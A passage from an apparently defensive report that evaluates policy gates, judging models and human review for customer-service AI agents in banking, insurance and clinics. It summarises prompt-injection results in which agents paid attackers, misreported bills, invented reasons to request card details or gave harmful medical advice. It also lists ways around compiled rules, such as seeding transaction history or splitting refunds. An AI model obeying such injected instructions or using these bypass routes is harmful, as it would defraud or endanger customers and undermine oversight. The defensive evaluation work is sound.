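The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% when it gave no reasons and 70.9% when it did. The drop to 68.9% is unlikely to be chance, but the drop to 70.9% could be. Even with reasons, retail success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while airline and telecoms each rose by about 2.5 points. A repeat with one of the models, on 100 tasks with four attempts at each, showed a similar pattern, and retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. LeanGuard lets an agent modify an order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy. This rule blocked 158 calls and may explain part of the retail loss.

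Explaining denials helped the agents recover. They met the missing requirement and completed the action in 48 of 526 cases (9%) when given a reason, compared with 34 of 620 (5%) without one. The policy prohibited many of the other actions, so a low rate is partly desirable, but some needed only an approval or a look-up. About three quarters of the recovered actions were in runs that ended in success, while the agents succeeded in only 35% of runs with a denial and no recovery. A clinic that adds a gate can therefore expect to pass more callers to staff, at least at first.

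### Protection against hidden instructions

A gate can also limit the damage from prompt injection, because it checks the call regardless of why the agent made it. Prompt injection tests measure the share of attacks that succeed and benign utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

Yu, Kim and Choi compared several defenses on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same small Gemma model as the agent.

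| Defense | Successful attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Limiting the tools available for each task | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, which writes rules for each request | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The gate blocked every call that targeted the attacker's account or used the attacker's password, so the zero result doesn't depend on the agent ignoring the instructions. But the benchmark misses one kind of harm. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent followed a hidden instruction by paying someone already in the customer's transaction history. The policy allowed payments to such people, so the gate didn't block them.

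The 8.3-point loss of benign utility is uncertain because there were only 16 legitimate tasks. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The team had also rewritten one clause of the banking policy to suit these tasks, so an unadjusted policy might reduce benign utility more.

Benign utility fell far more in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which take place in a workplace messaging app. Some of the first compiled rules there were inactive because of mismatched input names. Repairing one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced benign utility from 57.1% to 14.3%. Benign utility was 90.5% with no gate.

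The repaired rule blocks a message or a link when the user hasn't named its target. People in a messaging app often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted. The agent has to find that link by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both.

So this kind of rule interferes little with legitimate work where the customer names the target, as in a dispute over a particular withdrawal. It would interfere much more for an insurer whose agent pays repair shops, if the account number appears only on the invoice. FORGE shows a similar trade-off. When Palumbo and colleagues added its rules on the origin of data to an agent that already repeated the user's request, successful attacks across AgentDojo fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, and benign utility from 83.7% to 62.5%.

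### When the agent may only read

In LeanGuard's strongest security result, Sankar and colleagues tested an agent that was allowed to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything, and that had no way to obtain a confirmation. They used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in settings that include finance, medicine and telecoms. The gate reduced the success rate of attacks in the agent's instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent read from 22.3% to 3.8%. It also reduced the agent's success rate on benign tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

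Most of that loss came from the permissions, not from mistakes in the rules. Of the 1,918 legitimate runs that succeeded only without the gate, 810 needed a write the team hadn't authorized. Another 992 were medical runs in which the gate blocked the patient's registration. In finance, benign utility fell from 86.7% to zero.

Telecoms was the exception because its legitimate tasks rarely needed a write. Benign utility stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A firm whose agent only answers questions could get strong protection this way with almost no loss of utility. These results are weak evidence about agents that change records, because the team never tested DTap with legitimate writes allowed. In the attacks that still succeeded, the agent changed no records but told the user something harmful.

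### A second model as judge

A firm can use a second language model to check each write instead of compiling the rules. *PolicyGuard* gives this model the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for the tool being called. If the model blocks the call, it returns a message to the agent listing what is missing. The paper compares this method with ToolGuard's compiled Python checks on the 50 airline tasks, and the table shows the pass^4 results.

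| Agent and judge | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard did badly with Claude because it blocked legitimate changes. On the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude's pass^4 fell from 50.0% to 19.2% with ToolGuard but rose to 57.7% with the judge. On the 24 tasks that required a refusal, both guards raised pass^4 from 95.8% to 100%.

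Permitted requests are probably much more common among real customers than in this benchmark. If nine in ten requests called for a change, the same results would give a pass^4 of about 55% with no guard, 27% with ToolGuard and 62% with the judge. A guard with mediocre results on a benchmark full of forbidden requests could therefore perform very badly at a clinic where nearly every caller wants to move a visit.

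The comparison is unfair to compiled rules in general, though, because ToolGuard's checks had no access to the conversation in this test. NOMOS and LeanGuard both keep a record of the customer's confirmation.

Yu, Kim and Choi built their own version of the judge and compared it with the NOMOS gate. The agent completed about the same share of airline tasks with the judge (47.2%) as with the gate (47.6%). Pass^5 was 38% with the judge and 32% with the gate, but the difference could be chance. The average simulated conversation took 74% longer with the judge (37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3). The judge also needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate needed none. When a small local model served as the judge, pass^5 fell to 16%, so a bank that can't send customers' conversations to an outside provider has more reason to use compiled rules.

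The judge makes mistakes that a program wouldn't. It rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". It also let through a gift card payment after the agent claimed that the balance was sufficient. The booking system rejected that payment, but a gate that looked up the balance would have stopped it earlier. The judge also didn't reliably catch skipped look-ups. With GPT-5.4, on tasks that called for a change, the agent had skipped a required look-up before 29.1% of the writes it carried out with the judge in place, compared with 33.8% when there was no guard.

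Turning a policy into a checklist for a judge also involves translation. With GPT-5.4, the checklist raised pass^4 to 58%, from 48% when the judge had only the policy text. But the researchers found that, of the 43 requirements in the airline policy, the checklist covered 34 exactly, 8 partly and one not at all. It also gave the wrong free-baggage allowance. The judge could still refer to the full policy, which a compiled rule cannot do.

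A general safety classifier is a weaker substitute for compiled checks. It can miss a call that looks harmless but breaks a rule specific to one firm. When Sankar and colleagues tried ToolSafe, whose model is trained to recognize unsafe tool calls, the share of runs with a forbidden write fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, which could be chance.

A compiled rule is better when the answer is in a database, while the judge is better when a rule depends on what somebody meant, such as whether a traveler's reason for canceling counts as illness. A firm can use both, and limit the delay by calling the judge only for writes that the gate has already allowed.

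### Rules written for each request

Progent takes its rules from the user's request instead of the firm's policy. At the start of each task, a language model selects the tools and inputs the request should need, and a program blocks everything else. This suits a general assistant that has no written policy to compile.

Progent works less well when the request is vague. If a customer asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", no account is named, so the generated rule can't restrict the payment to the right one. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent in the banking test involved two requests of this kind. The test may understate Progent's effectiveness, since the small Gemma model wrote the rules. The Progent paper reports an attack success rate of 1.0% across AgentDojo when a model writes the rules. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell only from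 79.4% to 76.3%.

Progent did not help with ordinary policy violations. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, 2.0% of runs without Progent and 2.6% of runs with it included a forbidden write, a difference that could be due to chance. Task success fell from 72.7% without Progent to 66.9% with it. A customer may ask for exactly what the policy forbids, and rules based on the request provide no basis for blocking it. A bank with a written policy would benefit more from compiling that policy into checks.

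### Guidance through the whole conversation

A check before each write comes too late for some procedures. An agent helping a customer with a broken phone connection may have to test one setting, ask the customer to change it and test again, all without writing to a record. *PolicyGuide* turns the policy into a map of the steps. Before the agent answers each message, a second model identifies the completed steps and gives the agent instructions for the next one.

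With GPT-5.4 as both agent and guide, pass^4 on telecoms tasks rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. PolicyGuard's judge, which acts only when the agent tries to write, reached 20.2%. The gains were smaller in airline, from 46% to 62%, and in retail, from 59.6% to 61.4%, where the difference could be chance. Ordering rules may explain the larger gain in telecoms, where the researchers found that 54% of the policy requirements have to happen in a set order, compared with 5% in airline and 4% in retail.

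Successful runs also followed the procedure more often with the guide. The researchers checked the order of events in 160 telecoms runs for each system. The share with both the right result and every required step rose from 17.5% to 56.2%. Among runs with the right result, the share that missed a required step (false-passes) fell from about 65% to 37%. The number of false-passes barely changed because many more runs succeeded.

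The agent did much worse than the full system when it had the same map in its prompt but no second model to track progress. On a smaller set of telecoms tasks, pass^4 was 32.5% with the map alone and 67.5% with the full system. In retail, the map alone lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%.

The guide cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task, and conversations took more than five times as long. In retail, the average rose from 35 to 194 seconds. Customers might accept the delay in a written chat, but on the phone they would hear long silences.

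The guide also can't replace a gate. It blocks the first write that the map doesn't allow, but then stops blocking until the customer's next message, so an agent that tries again gets through. A firm would do best to use it for long procedures with a fixed order and to keep a gate in front of the tools that write.

### From airlines to banks and clinics

None of these experiments compiled a real bank's dispute policy, an insurer's rules for changing cover or a clinic's booking procedure. AgentDojo's banking tasks are closest to a bank's work, but they involve an assistant managing its user's own account, and the researchers wrote the policy. The closest to a healthcare test is FORGE's trial on a system that investigates the side effects of drugs. With instructions alone, its agents made 40 unauthorized requests for US drug data in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and were just as accurate,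 but the work took about 20% longer.

The customers in the service benchmarks were also simulated. A language model playing a customer will usually answer a fourth request for confirmation, but a person on the phone may hang up, so the tests could understate how many customers a strict gate would leave unserved.

The figures from small models probably overstate the benefit to a firm with a frontier agent. NOMOS's 26-fold reduction in violations was for an agent that broke the policy in two thirds of its airline writes. The stronger agents tested with FORGE already completed 86.3% of retail tasks without it and gained about one percentage point with it. A gate would still be useful with a strong agent, since a rare wrong write can be serious, but a firm shouldn't expect a large rise in completed tasks.

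A firm that already makes customers approve changes on a separate screen will probably also gain less from compiled checks. Most of NOMOS's refusals came from the confirmation rule, and the screen already provides much of that rule's benefit. CXBENCH's software enforced confirmation in this way, yet its banking agents still rarely followed the whole procedure. A gate is well suited to enforcing some of the steps they missed, such as checking who owns a record, but much of the rest concerned what the agent told the customer.

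## Which duties cannot be reduced to a check on a tool call?

A gate that checks tool calls can block a dispute over someone else's transaction, but it can't stop an agent from promising the customer that the money will be back by Friday, because the promise is a message and not a tool call. Other duties depend on noticing something about the customer that isn't in any record. Before a firm turns its policy into checks, it should sort the clauses by the information needed to tell whether the agent has complied.

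| Duty | Bank | Insurer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidable from records and the call's inputs | The disputed transaction belongs to the customer | The caller has authority over the contract | The patient has the referral that the visit requires |
| About what the agent says | Tell the customer to confirm the complaint in writing, and where to send the letter | Don't promise that a claim will succeed | Don't tell a patient that a symptom is harmless |
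| Needs judgment | Recognize that a customer is in financial hardship | Recognize that a bereaved caller doesn't understand what she is canceling | Recognize that a symptom the patient mentions while booking is urgent |

Many real clauses belong in more than one row. To follow "offer a payment plan to customers in financial hardship", an agent has to recognize hardship, describe the plan accurately and offer only plans for which the account qualifies. A gate can check whether the account qualifies, but the firm needs other controls to ensure that the agent recognizes hardship and describes the plan accurately.

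### The notice in the ATM dispute

Rule 4 of the ATM dispute, which comes from Regulation E, requires the agent to tell the customer about the written confirmation and where to send it. The task file that Yu and colleagues wrote for this case doesn't require exact wording, so the agent can explain the notice naturally. But somebody has to read the conversation to check whether the agent gave the right address.

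A bank can make much of this duty checkable by taking the wording away from the agent:

1. Compliance staff write the notice once, with a space for the address.
2. Engineers build a notice tool that accepts only the complaint's number, so the agent can call it but can't change the text.
3. The tool fills in the address from the bank's settings, posts the message in the chat or plays it on the phone, and logs the complaint number, the version of the text and the time.
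4. The gate refuses to file the dispute until that log entry exists.

In the NOMOS format, the new rule would be a PRECONDITION on submit_dispute with a predicate such as written_notice_sent_if_required. The evaluator needs data on whether the customer complained orally and whether the bank requires a letter. If either fact is missing, the predicate should be false.

The tool has to send the notice itself. CXBENCH's banking tools include record_reg_e_timeline_disclosure. If a bank's version of this tool only logged the agent's report that it had given the notice, the gate would still depend on that report being true.

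The bank also has to decide whether the log entry refers to the complaint or to a particular draft. In the insurance run with the corrected draft, the agent's notices covered only the first version. A notice about a new insurance premium should be tied to the draft, but a notice about where to send a letter can be tied to the complaint, because the address stays the same when the amount changes.

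A gate can block a tool call, but it can't make the agent give a notice. If the customer reports the missing $40 and hangs up before the agent tries to file anything, the gate never checks whether the notice was given. The bank would do better to have the runtime send the notice as soon as the agent records an oral complaint, and keep the gate's rule as a second safeguard.

The log entry shows that the bank sent the right words, but not that the customer read them, heard them clearly, or understood that a quick provisional credit may depend on a letter. The agent could also undermine those words in its next message by saying that nobody checks for the letter. A bank could ask the customer to pick the next step from a short list, which would give some evidence of understanding. But it shouldn't delay the complaint over a wrong answer, because the customer has already given valid notice.

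This method works for things the agent must say, but not for things it must never say, because there is no event to require. CXBENCH's rules, for example, prohibit unsupported promises about the outcome and unlawful threats to disconnect a service. A program can catch a message that asks for a full card number, but a promise can be worded in too many ways for a list of phrases to catch.

### Harm in the reply

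Sankar and colleagues measured how much harm an agent can do through its replies while LeanGuard checks its tool calls. They tested their read-only agents on DTap, a benchmark in which some customer-service and travel attacks are judged only by the text of the reply. These attacks succeeded in 130 of 430 runs with LeanGuard (30.2%) and in 188 of 459 without it (41.0%). With LeanGuard, the rate ranged from 14.8% to 48.3%, depending on the model.

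LeanGuard doesn't check replies, so the 11-point difference shouldn't count as protection. Blocked calls may have changed the conversation, and the benchmark also left more of the guarded runs unscored than the unguarded ones.

Across all the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate. The agent made no tool call in 158 of them and only read records in the other 131. In some of these attacks, it misreported the amount of a bill, made false claims about the firm's policy, or invented a reason to ask for the customer's passport or card details.

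The difference between acting and speaking is clearest in the medical results. The table gives success rates for attacks placed in the agent's instructions.

| What the attacker wanted | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessarily expensive drug | 61.7% | 37.0% |
| High-cost billing | 61.3% | 27.9% |
| Advice that ignores an allergy | 57.5% | 26.4% |
| A manipulated diagnosis | 53.0% | 25.5% |
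| Billing for a costlier service than the patient received | 43.7% | 21.4% |
| Unnecessary personal data | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| A high-cost test | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Excessive tests | 41.4% | 0.0% |

The last three attacks need a tool call, and the gate stopped all of them. The other five can succeed through the agent's reply alone. They succeeded 21% to 37% of the time, even though the gate had refused to register patients in most of these runs, so the agents could do little except talk.

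These are success rates for deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an agent would say such things to an ordinary patient. But ordinary mistakes can also be costly. Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misdescribed the bereavement fare, even though the chatbot changed no record.

### Can another model check what the agent says?

Yu, Kim and Choi leave rules about what an agent says out of NOMOS and describe text filters as a complement to it. One such filter, Llama Guard, classifies messages against a general list of unsafe content, so it would miss a false promise about one bank's refunds. To catch that, a firm needs a model that judges the message using the bank's policy and the conversation.

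CXBENCH provides the most relevant evidence on how reliable such a judge is. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human expert on 88% of the 120 conversations used to develop it. But a judge that failed every conversation would have agreed on 78%, because the expert failed 93 of them. The expert also failed 10 (30%) of the 33 conversations that the judge passed. Only one expert, a software engineer, labeled these conversations, and a compliance officer might have labeled some of them differently.

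These proportions depend on how often agents break the rules. If only 10% of a bank's conversations contained a breach and the judge made errors at the same rates as in CXBENCH, it would pass about 777 of every 1,000 conversations, of which 11 would contain a breach. It would fail about 223, of which 133 would contain no breach. The bank could trust a pass far more than in the benchmark, but its staff would spend most of their reviewing time on false alarms.

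Changing the judge can also change the results. Yu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade 720 of the same conversations. The two judges' combined verdicts on procedure agreed in 92% of cases, but the share of GLM-5.1's runs with both the right record and the right procedure rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. A firm that replaces its judging model should therefore regrade some old conversations before concluding that its agent has improved.

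### Policies with more than one reading

Some clauses have no single correct reading for a gate or a judge to apply. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such clauses in Amazon's return policy. In one task, a customer wants to return headphones after testing them for about two hours. The policy accepts most items in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase. An agent could defensibly give a full or partial refund, refuse, or pass the case to a person.

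The team ran four models on 400 scenarios, which combined 40 return requests with ten customer personalities. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and all four reached different outcomes in 13.3%. Part of the disagreement arose because each model was inconsistent when given the same scenario again. When the team repeated 98 scenarios three times, GPT-4.1 matched its own earlier outcome 69.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

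Three human annotators marked every outcome they considered plausible for ten of the requests, and they too disagreed on at least one outcome in nine of them. The researchers chose the requests for their ambiguity, so these figures don't apply to ordinary returns.

A programmer could compile the headphones clause by treating any item with a broken seal as used. The results would be consistent, but the programmer would have made a decision that belongs to the policy's owner. In a smaller experiment, Borkakoty and colleagues clarified the ambiguous clauses and raised the average score on every dimension they measured. Adding a fixed rule to the prompt did worse than clarifying the policy, because the rule sometimes forced an outcome that contradicted the agent's reasoning. A language model graded these results and no gate enforced the rule, so this is weak evidence against compiled checks.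 The experiment still suggests that a firm should settle what a clause means in the policy before anyone compiles it.

Using a model as the judge wouldn't remove the ambiguity. When three models scored the same 320 DRIP-R conversations for policy adherence, one averaged 4.6 out of 5 and the other two averaged about 2.6. If a firm blocked every reply that scored below 3, which customers got refunds could depend on the model it chose as judge.

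### When a permitted write is the wrong response

In other difficult cases, the rules are clear and the agent follows them, but the customer needs something else:

- A bank customer reports the missing $40 and mentions that it was her food money for the week. The agent files a perfect dispute and moves on.
- A recently widowed woman asks her insurer to cancel "everything in his name". She has authority over the contract and approves the exact draft, but her own car is on the same policy.
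- A patient postpones a heart check-up by a month and mentions that climbing stairs now leaves him breathless. The new slot is free, and he confirms it.

These cases could satisfy every compiled rule, so the gate would allow all three writes. The log would contain no denials to alert anyone to a problem.

A firm can turn some of this into facts that a gate can check. The clinic's agent could ask everyone who postpones a visit whether their symptoms are new or getting worse, and record the answer from a fixed list. For answers that clinicians have flagged, the gate would block the change until a nurse has spoken to the patient. The insurer could require a member of staff to approve any cancellation that leaves a customer without cover. In both cases the gate checks that the right person has made a decision, but not that the decision was good.

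Fixed questions will miss some important facts, because customers often mention them while talking about something else. A list of trigger words would miss "my arm's gone funny" and wrongly flag "no chest pain". A language model handles varied wording better, but it may not ask the right follow-up questions.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in six fields, including health consultations and customer service. It scored the health tasks by how much of the expected questioning each model covered. MiniMax M3 scored highest on these, with 62 out of 100, but came last in customer service, with 23. A clinic's booking agent needs both abilities, so a good score in one field would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

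The benchmark also gives each model the same task with several simulated users, who differ in what they disclose and how much explanation they want. Models that did well on the tasks weren't always good at meeting the needs users expressed. A bank that tests its agent only with patient, articulate customers could therefore miss how it treats confused or frightened ones.

### When a refusal does the harm

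Compiled rules can be unfair to unusual customers. A bank's system may have no field for a son's legal authority over his mother's account, and a blind customer may be unable to use the confirmation screen. An experienced clerk would probably help them both, but a gate will refuse them every time. A firm that counts only forbidden writes will treat each refusal as a success, even though the son's bills go unpaid and the blind customer's money stays missing.

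Leaving the decision to the agent also creates fairness problems. In DRIP-R, highly extraverted and anxious customers got slightly more favorable results, while agreeable customers got slightly less favorable ones. The agent's assigned personality had a larger effect. Agents told to be direct refused the most refunds with every model, and agents told to be very helpful refused the fewest. A compiled rule doesn't give better terms to a customer who makes more fuss. That is a good reason to use one where the policy is clear, but it doesn't help a customer whose situation the policy's writers never considered.

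Those customers need an exception route. Instead of repeating a blocked call, the agent could use a tool to send staff the request, the rule that failed and the customer's explanation. If a member of staff accepts the son's documents, the bank records that decision as trusted evidence, and the gate can allow the payment. The approval should cover one action on one account and include the approver's name. The agent must not be able to write that record.

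The firm also has to measure wrongful refusals. Before launch, replaying old conversations, as Yu, Kim and Choi did, can reveal a rule that blocks legitimate work. After launch, staff can read a random sample of refusals. If the gate refuses 1,000 calls in a month and staff find 8 wrong refusals in a sample of 100, the best estimate for the month is 80, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 150. The sample has to include customers who gave up, because counting only the refusals that staff later overturn would leave out everyone who never reached a person.

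### Handing the case to a person

The usual solution for cases that a gate can't decide is to transfer them to a human, but transfers need rules too. A judging model reviewed the calls that LeanGuard had allowed and flagged 182, of which 23 were transfers to a human. The compiled policy had no rule about when an agent may transfer a customer, so an agent could transfer a difficult but routine request as easily as an emergency.

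A transfer also helps only if somebody responds in time. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* states that clinicians typically answer patients' electronic messages when they can and in order of arrival. If the booking agent reports the breathless patient through such an inbox, the report may wait behind requests for repeat prescriptions. A clinic needs a live transfer for urgent symptoms and a plan for what the agent does when nobody answers.

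The number of transfers also matters. If an agent takes 6,000 calls a day and transfers 5% of them to staff, at six minutes each, those calls take 30 staff-hours a day. A firm that cuts staff because it expects the agent to do the work may have nobody left to take the difficult cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue gets too long. It also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its tools and reverse its pending actions.

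### How well do people catch an agent's errors?

Human reviewers miss many errors, even when checking is their only task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve got a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

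In the second study, participants judged finished results with the help of three different summaries of the agent's work.

| Summary | Wrong results recognized | Correct results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A clerk reviewing a dispute could make the same mistake if the screen shows a tidy series of completed steps. The list of requirements and assumptions worked better, though the comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. In the ATM case, such a list might show that the agent assumed the disputed amount was $100.

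The researchers then used these findings to build a better display. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small, and the participants were technology company employees checking web research, so the percentages may not apply to bank staff working from account records.

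Trained professionals can also accept wrong automated results. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots almost always edited AI-drafted replies before sending them. These edits show that they read the drafts, but not how many errors they missed. The time savings were inconsistent.

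*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, so there is little evidence from real workplaces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works. Such supervision is reasonable for an insurer's rare cancellations but impractical for thousands of short calls a day.

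A firm therefore has to test its own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. A bank could occasionally add a test dispute that lists $100 instead of $40, provided the test dispute can never reach the live system. The firm should also record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agent, because a reviewer who approves every draft within seconds is probably not checking them.

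The test should penalize needless interventions too, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this with AI supervisors in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action with another. It loses credit for letting a mistake through and for disrupting an agent that would have succeeded. A bank could score its staff the same way by mixing correct drafts with the faulty ones. It could also have staff handle some disputes from start to finish, so they keep the skills needed to recognize a bad draft.

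## What evidence should a firm have before an agent may write to production records?

Even if a firm's gate has passed every test and its reviewers catch most planted errors, the firm may still not know whether its agent should change live records. An assurance case combines such results into a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written these cases for decades. In England, the health service's standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require a clinical safety case from makers of health software and from organizations that deploy it. Regulators have not prescribed an assurance case for service agents, so the one below for the ATM dispute is a proposal that applies established methods to a new kind of system.

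### The argument, from the top down

The top claim has to be narrow enough that evidence could disprove it, and "the agent is safe" is too vague for that. A bank could instead make a claim about logged-in customers who dispute cash-machine withdrawals of up to $500. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's filings will break the policy, and staff will find and correct any wrong filing within two business days. This depends on five assumptions:

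1. No write reaches the records without passing the gate.
2. The facts that the gate reads are true and current.
3. The compiled rules match the written policy.
4. Every duty outside the compiled rules has another safeguard.
5. The bank can find and reverse the errors that still get through.

Access controls provide the best evidence that no write bypasses the gate. If only the gate holds a credential that can change dispute records, the agent cannot change them directly without going through the gate. Engineers can test this by trying to write from the agent's environment with every credential they find there. The bank can then check daily that each change in the database's log matches an approved call in the gate's log. The bank also needs a list of indirect writes. For example, an agent that can email the back office "please close this dispute" can change a record through a clerk who trusts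 the email.

To show that the gate's facts are accurate, the bank can take a random sample of decisions and compare the facts used in each with the account system's records at the time of that decision. An engineer can also change the owner of a test account and measure how long the change takes to reach the gate. Disconnecting the ownership data in a test system should make the gate deny every dispute.

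Evidence that the rules match the policy includes replayed conversations, tests with deliberately broken rules, and a grid of policy clauses against write tools. The policy's owner should sign off the grid.

A gate can enforce only the parts of a policy that have been compiled into its rules. When Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, a judging model flagged a policy breach in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% with the gate and its explanations, even though the gate had let through no call that its rules forbid. The judging model makes mistakes, but it also checked parts of the policy that nobody had compiled. A bank should list every uncompiled clause with its safeguard and how often that safeguard fails. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, the bank should record the clause as a known gap.

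For the fifth assumption, the bank needs timed drills in which staff find and repair wrong records. Someone outside the project should then try to refute the whole case, and the bank should decide beforehand which results would make it withdraw the agent's authority.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose each write breaks the policy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

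(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent commits no violations in n trials, the upper limit on its true violation rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The NOMOS gate stopped every payment to the attacker in 288 attacked banking runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If a single violation occurs, a firm needs over 50% more trials to establish the same limit.

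| Violations found | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Even after 30,000 trials without a violation, an agent could cause harm at scale. If the true violation rate were at the upper bound of 1 in 10,000, a bank whose agent makes 100,000 writes a month would expect ten violations a month. The true rate could also be zero, because the bound is only the highest rate the test has not ruled out.

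The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark runs are rarely independent. Yu, Kim and Choi obtained their 288 runs by combining 16 legitimate tasks with nine attack goals and running each combination twice. An agent that handles one version of a task safely will probably handle the next version safely too, so the bound depends heavily on what counts as one trial.

| What counts as one independent trial | Number | 95% upper bound |
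|---|---|---|
| Every run | 288 | 1.0% |
| Every combination of task and attack goal | 144 | 2.1% |
| Every legitimate task | 16 | 17% |
| Every attack goal | 9 | 28% |

The effective number of trials is between the number of tasks and the number of runs. It is commonly approximated as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 18 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 288 runs count as about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the firm has to assume a value. It would do better to spend its budget on new tasks and repeat tasks only to measure consistency.

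Running 30,000 simulated conversations is feasible. It would take about a week to run them one at a time if each took 21 seconds, the average for an airline conversation with the NOMOS gate. Writing 30,000 different and realistic customers is much harder. The firm also needs a grader, and if the grader misses violations as often as the CXBENCH judge did (10 in 93), the requirement rises to about 34,000 conversations.

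### Why testing can't certify rare failures

If a bank starts by treating every violation rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean trials (trials without a violation), the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 30,000 clean trials, the bank has a 50% chance of another 30,000, but only a 23% chance of a clean month of 100,000 writes. A bank could start from a more favorable assumption if it had good reason, independent of the test, to trust its design.

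Real customers may also behave differently from test customers. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses from banks, insurers, technology companies and others. Some warned that a model can behave very differently in live use than it did in validation, and a few added that rare, high-impact events are difficult to test for. These are respondents' opinions, not the regulator's policy, but increasing the test sample size would not resolve their concerns.

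A gate makes the problem more manageable because the bank can measure two things separately:

violation rate = (share of proposed writes that are forbidden) × (share of forbidden writes that the gate allows)

A gate needs less testing when the agent proposes fewer forbidden writes. If at most 2% of the agent's proposed writes are forbidden, and the gate blocks all of 600 different forbidden writes in testing, the gate's miss rate is at most about 0.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives at most about 1 forbidden write getting through per 10,000 proposed. Showing this without measuring the two rates separately would take 30,000 trials. For an agent like the one in the NOMOS airline tests, which broke the policy in 66% of its writes without a gate, the gate would have to block about 20,000 forbidden test writes to reach the same figure.

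The probability calculation is standard, but using it this way is a proposal with weaknesses. The 600 test cases have to resemble the forbidden writes the agent would actually attempt. Each bound also has its own chance of being wrong, so two 95% bounds guarantee only 90% confidence in their product. If the compiler misreads a clause, the tests may contain the same error.

Adversarial testing finds weaknesses that random cases would miss. The testers should see the compiled rules, as a determined attacker eventually might, and look for ways around them. They could send a customer a small payment to get an account into the transaction history, split a large refund across several calls, or ask for a change while the ownership system is down. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the bank can't calculate a failure rate if the testers find nothing, because that result depends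 on their skill and budget as well as on the agent.

### Which writes are riskiest?

A 1 in 10,000 error rate may be acceptable for appointment changes but too high for payments. Ranking writes by their consequences is ordinary risk management. Firms usually consider how easily they can reverse a write, how much money it involves and how badly it could hurt someone.

| | Moved appointment | Changed life insurance beneficiary | Outgoing payment |
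|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm undo it? | Yes, until another patient takes the slot | Easily while the insured person is alive, perhaps never afterwards | Often not, because instant payments are generally final |
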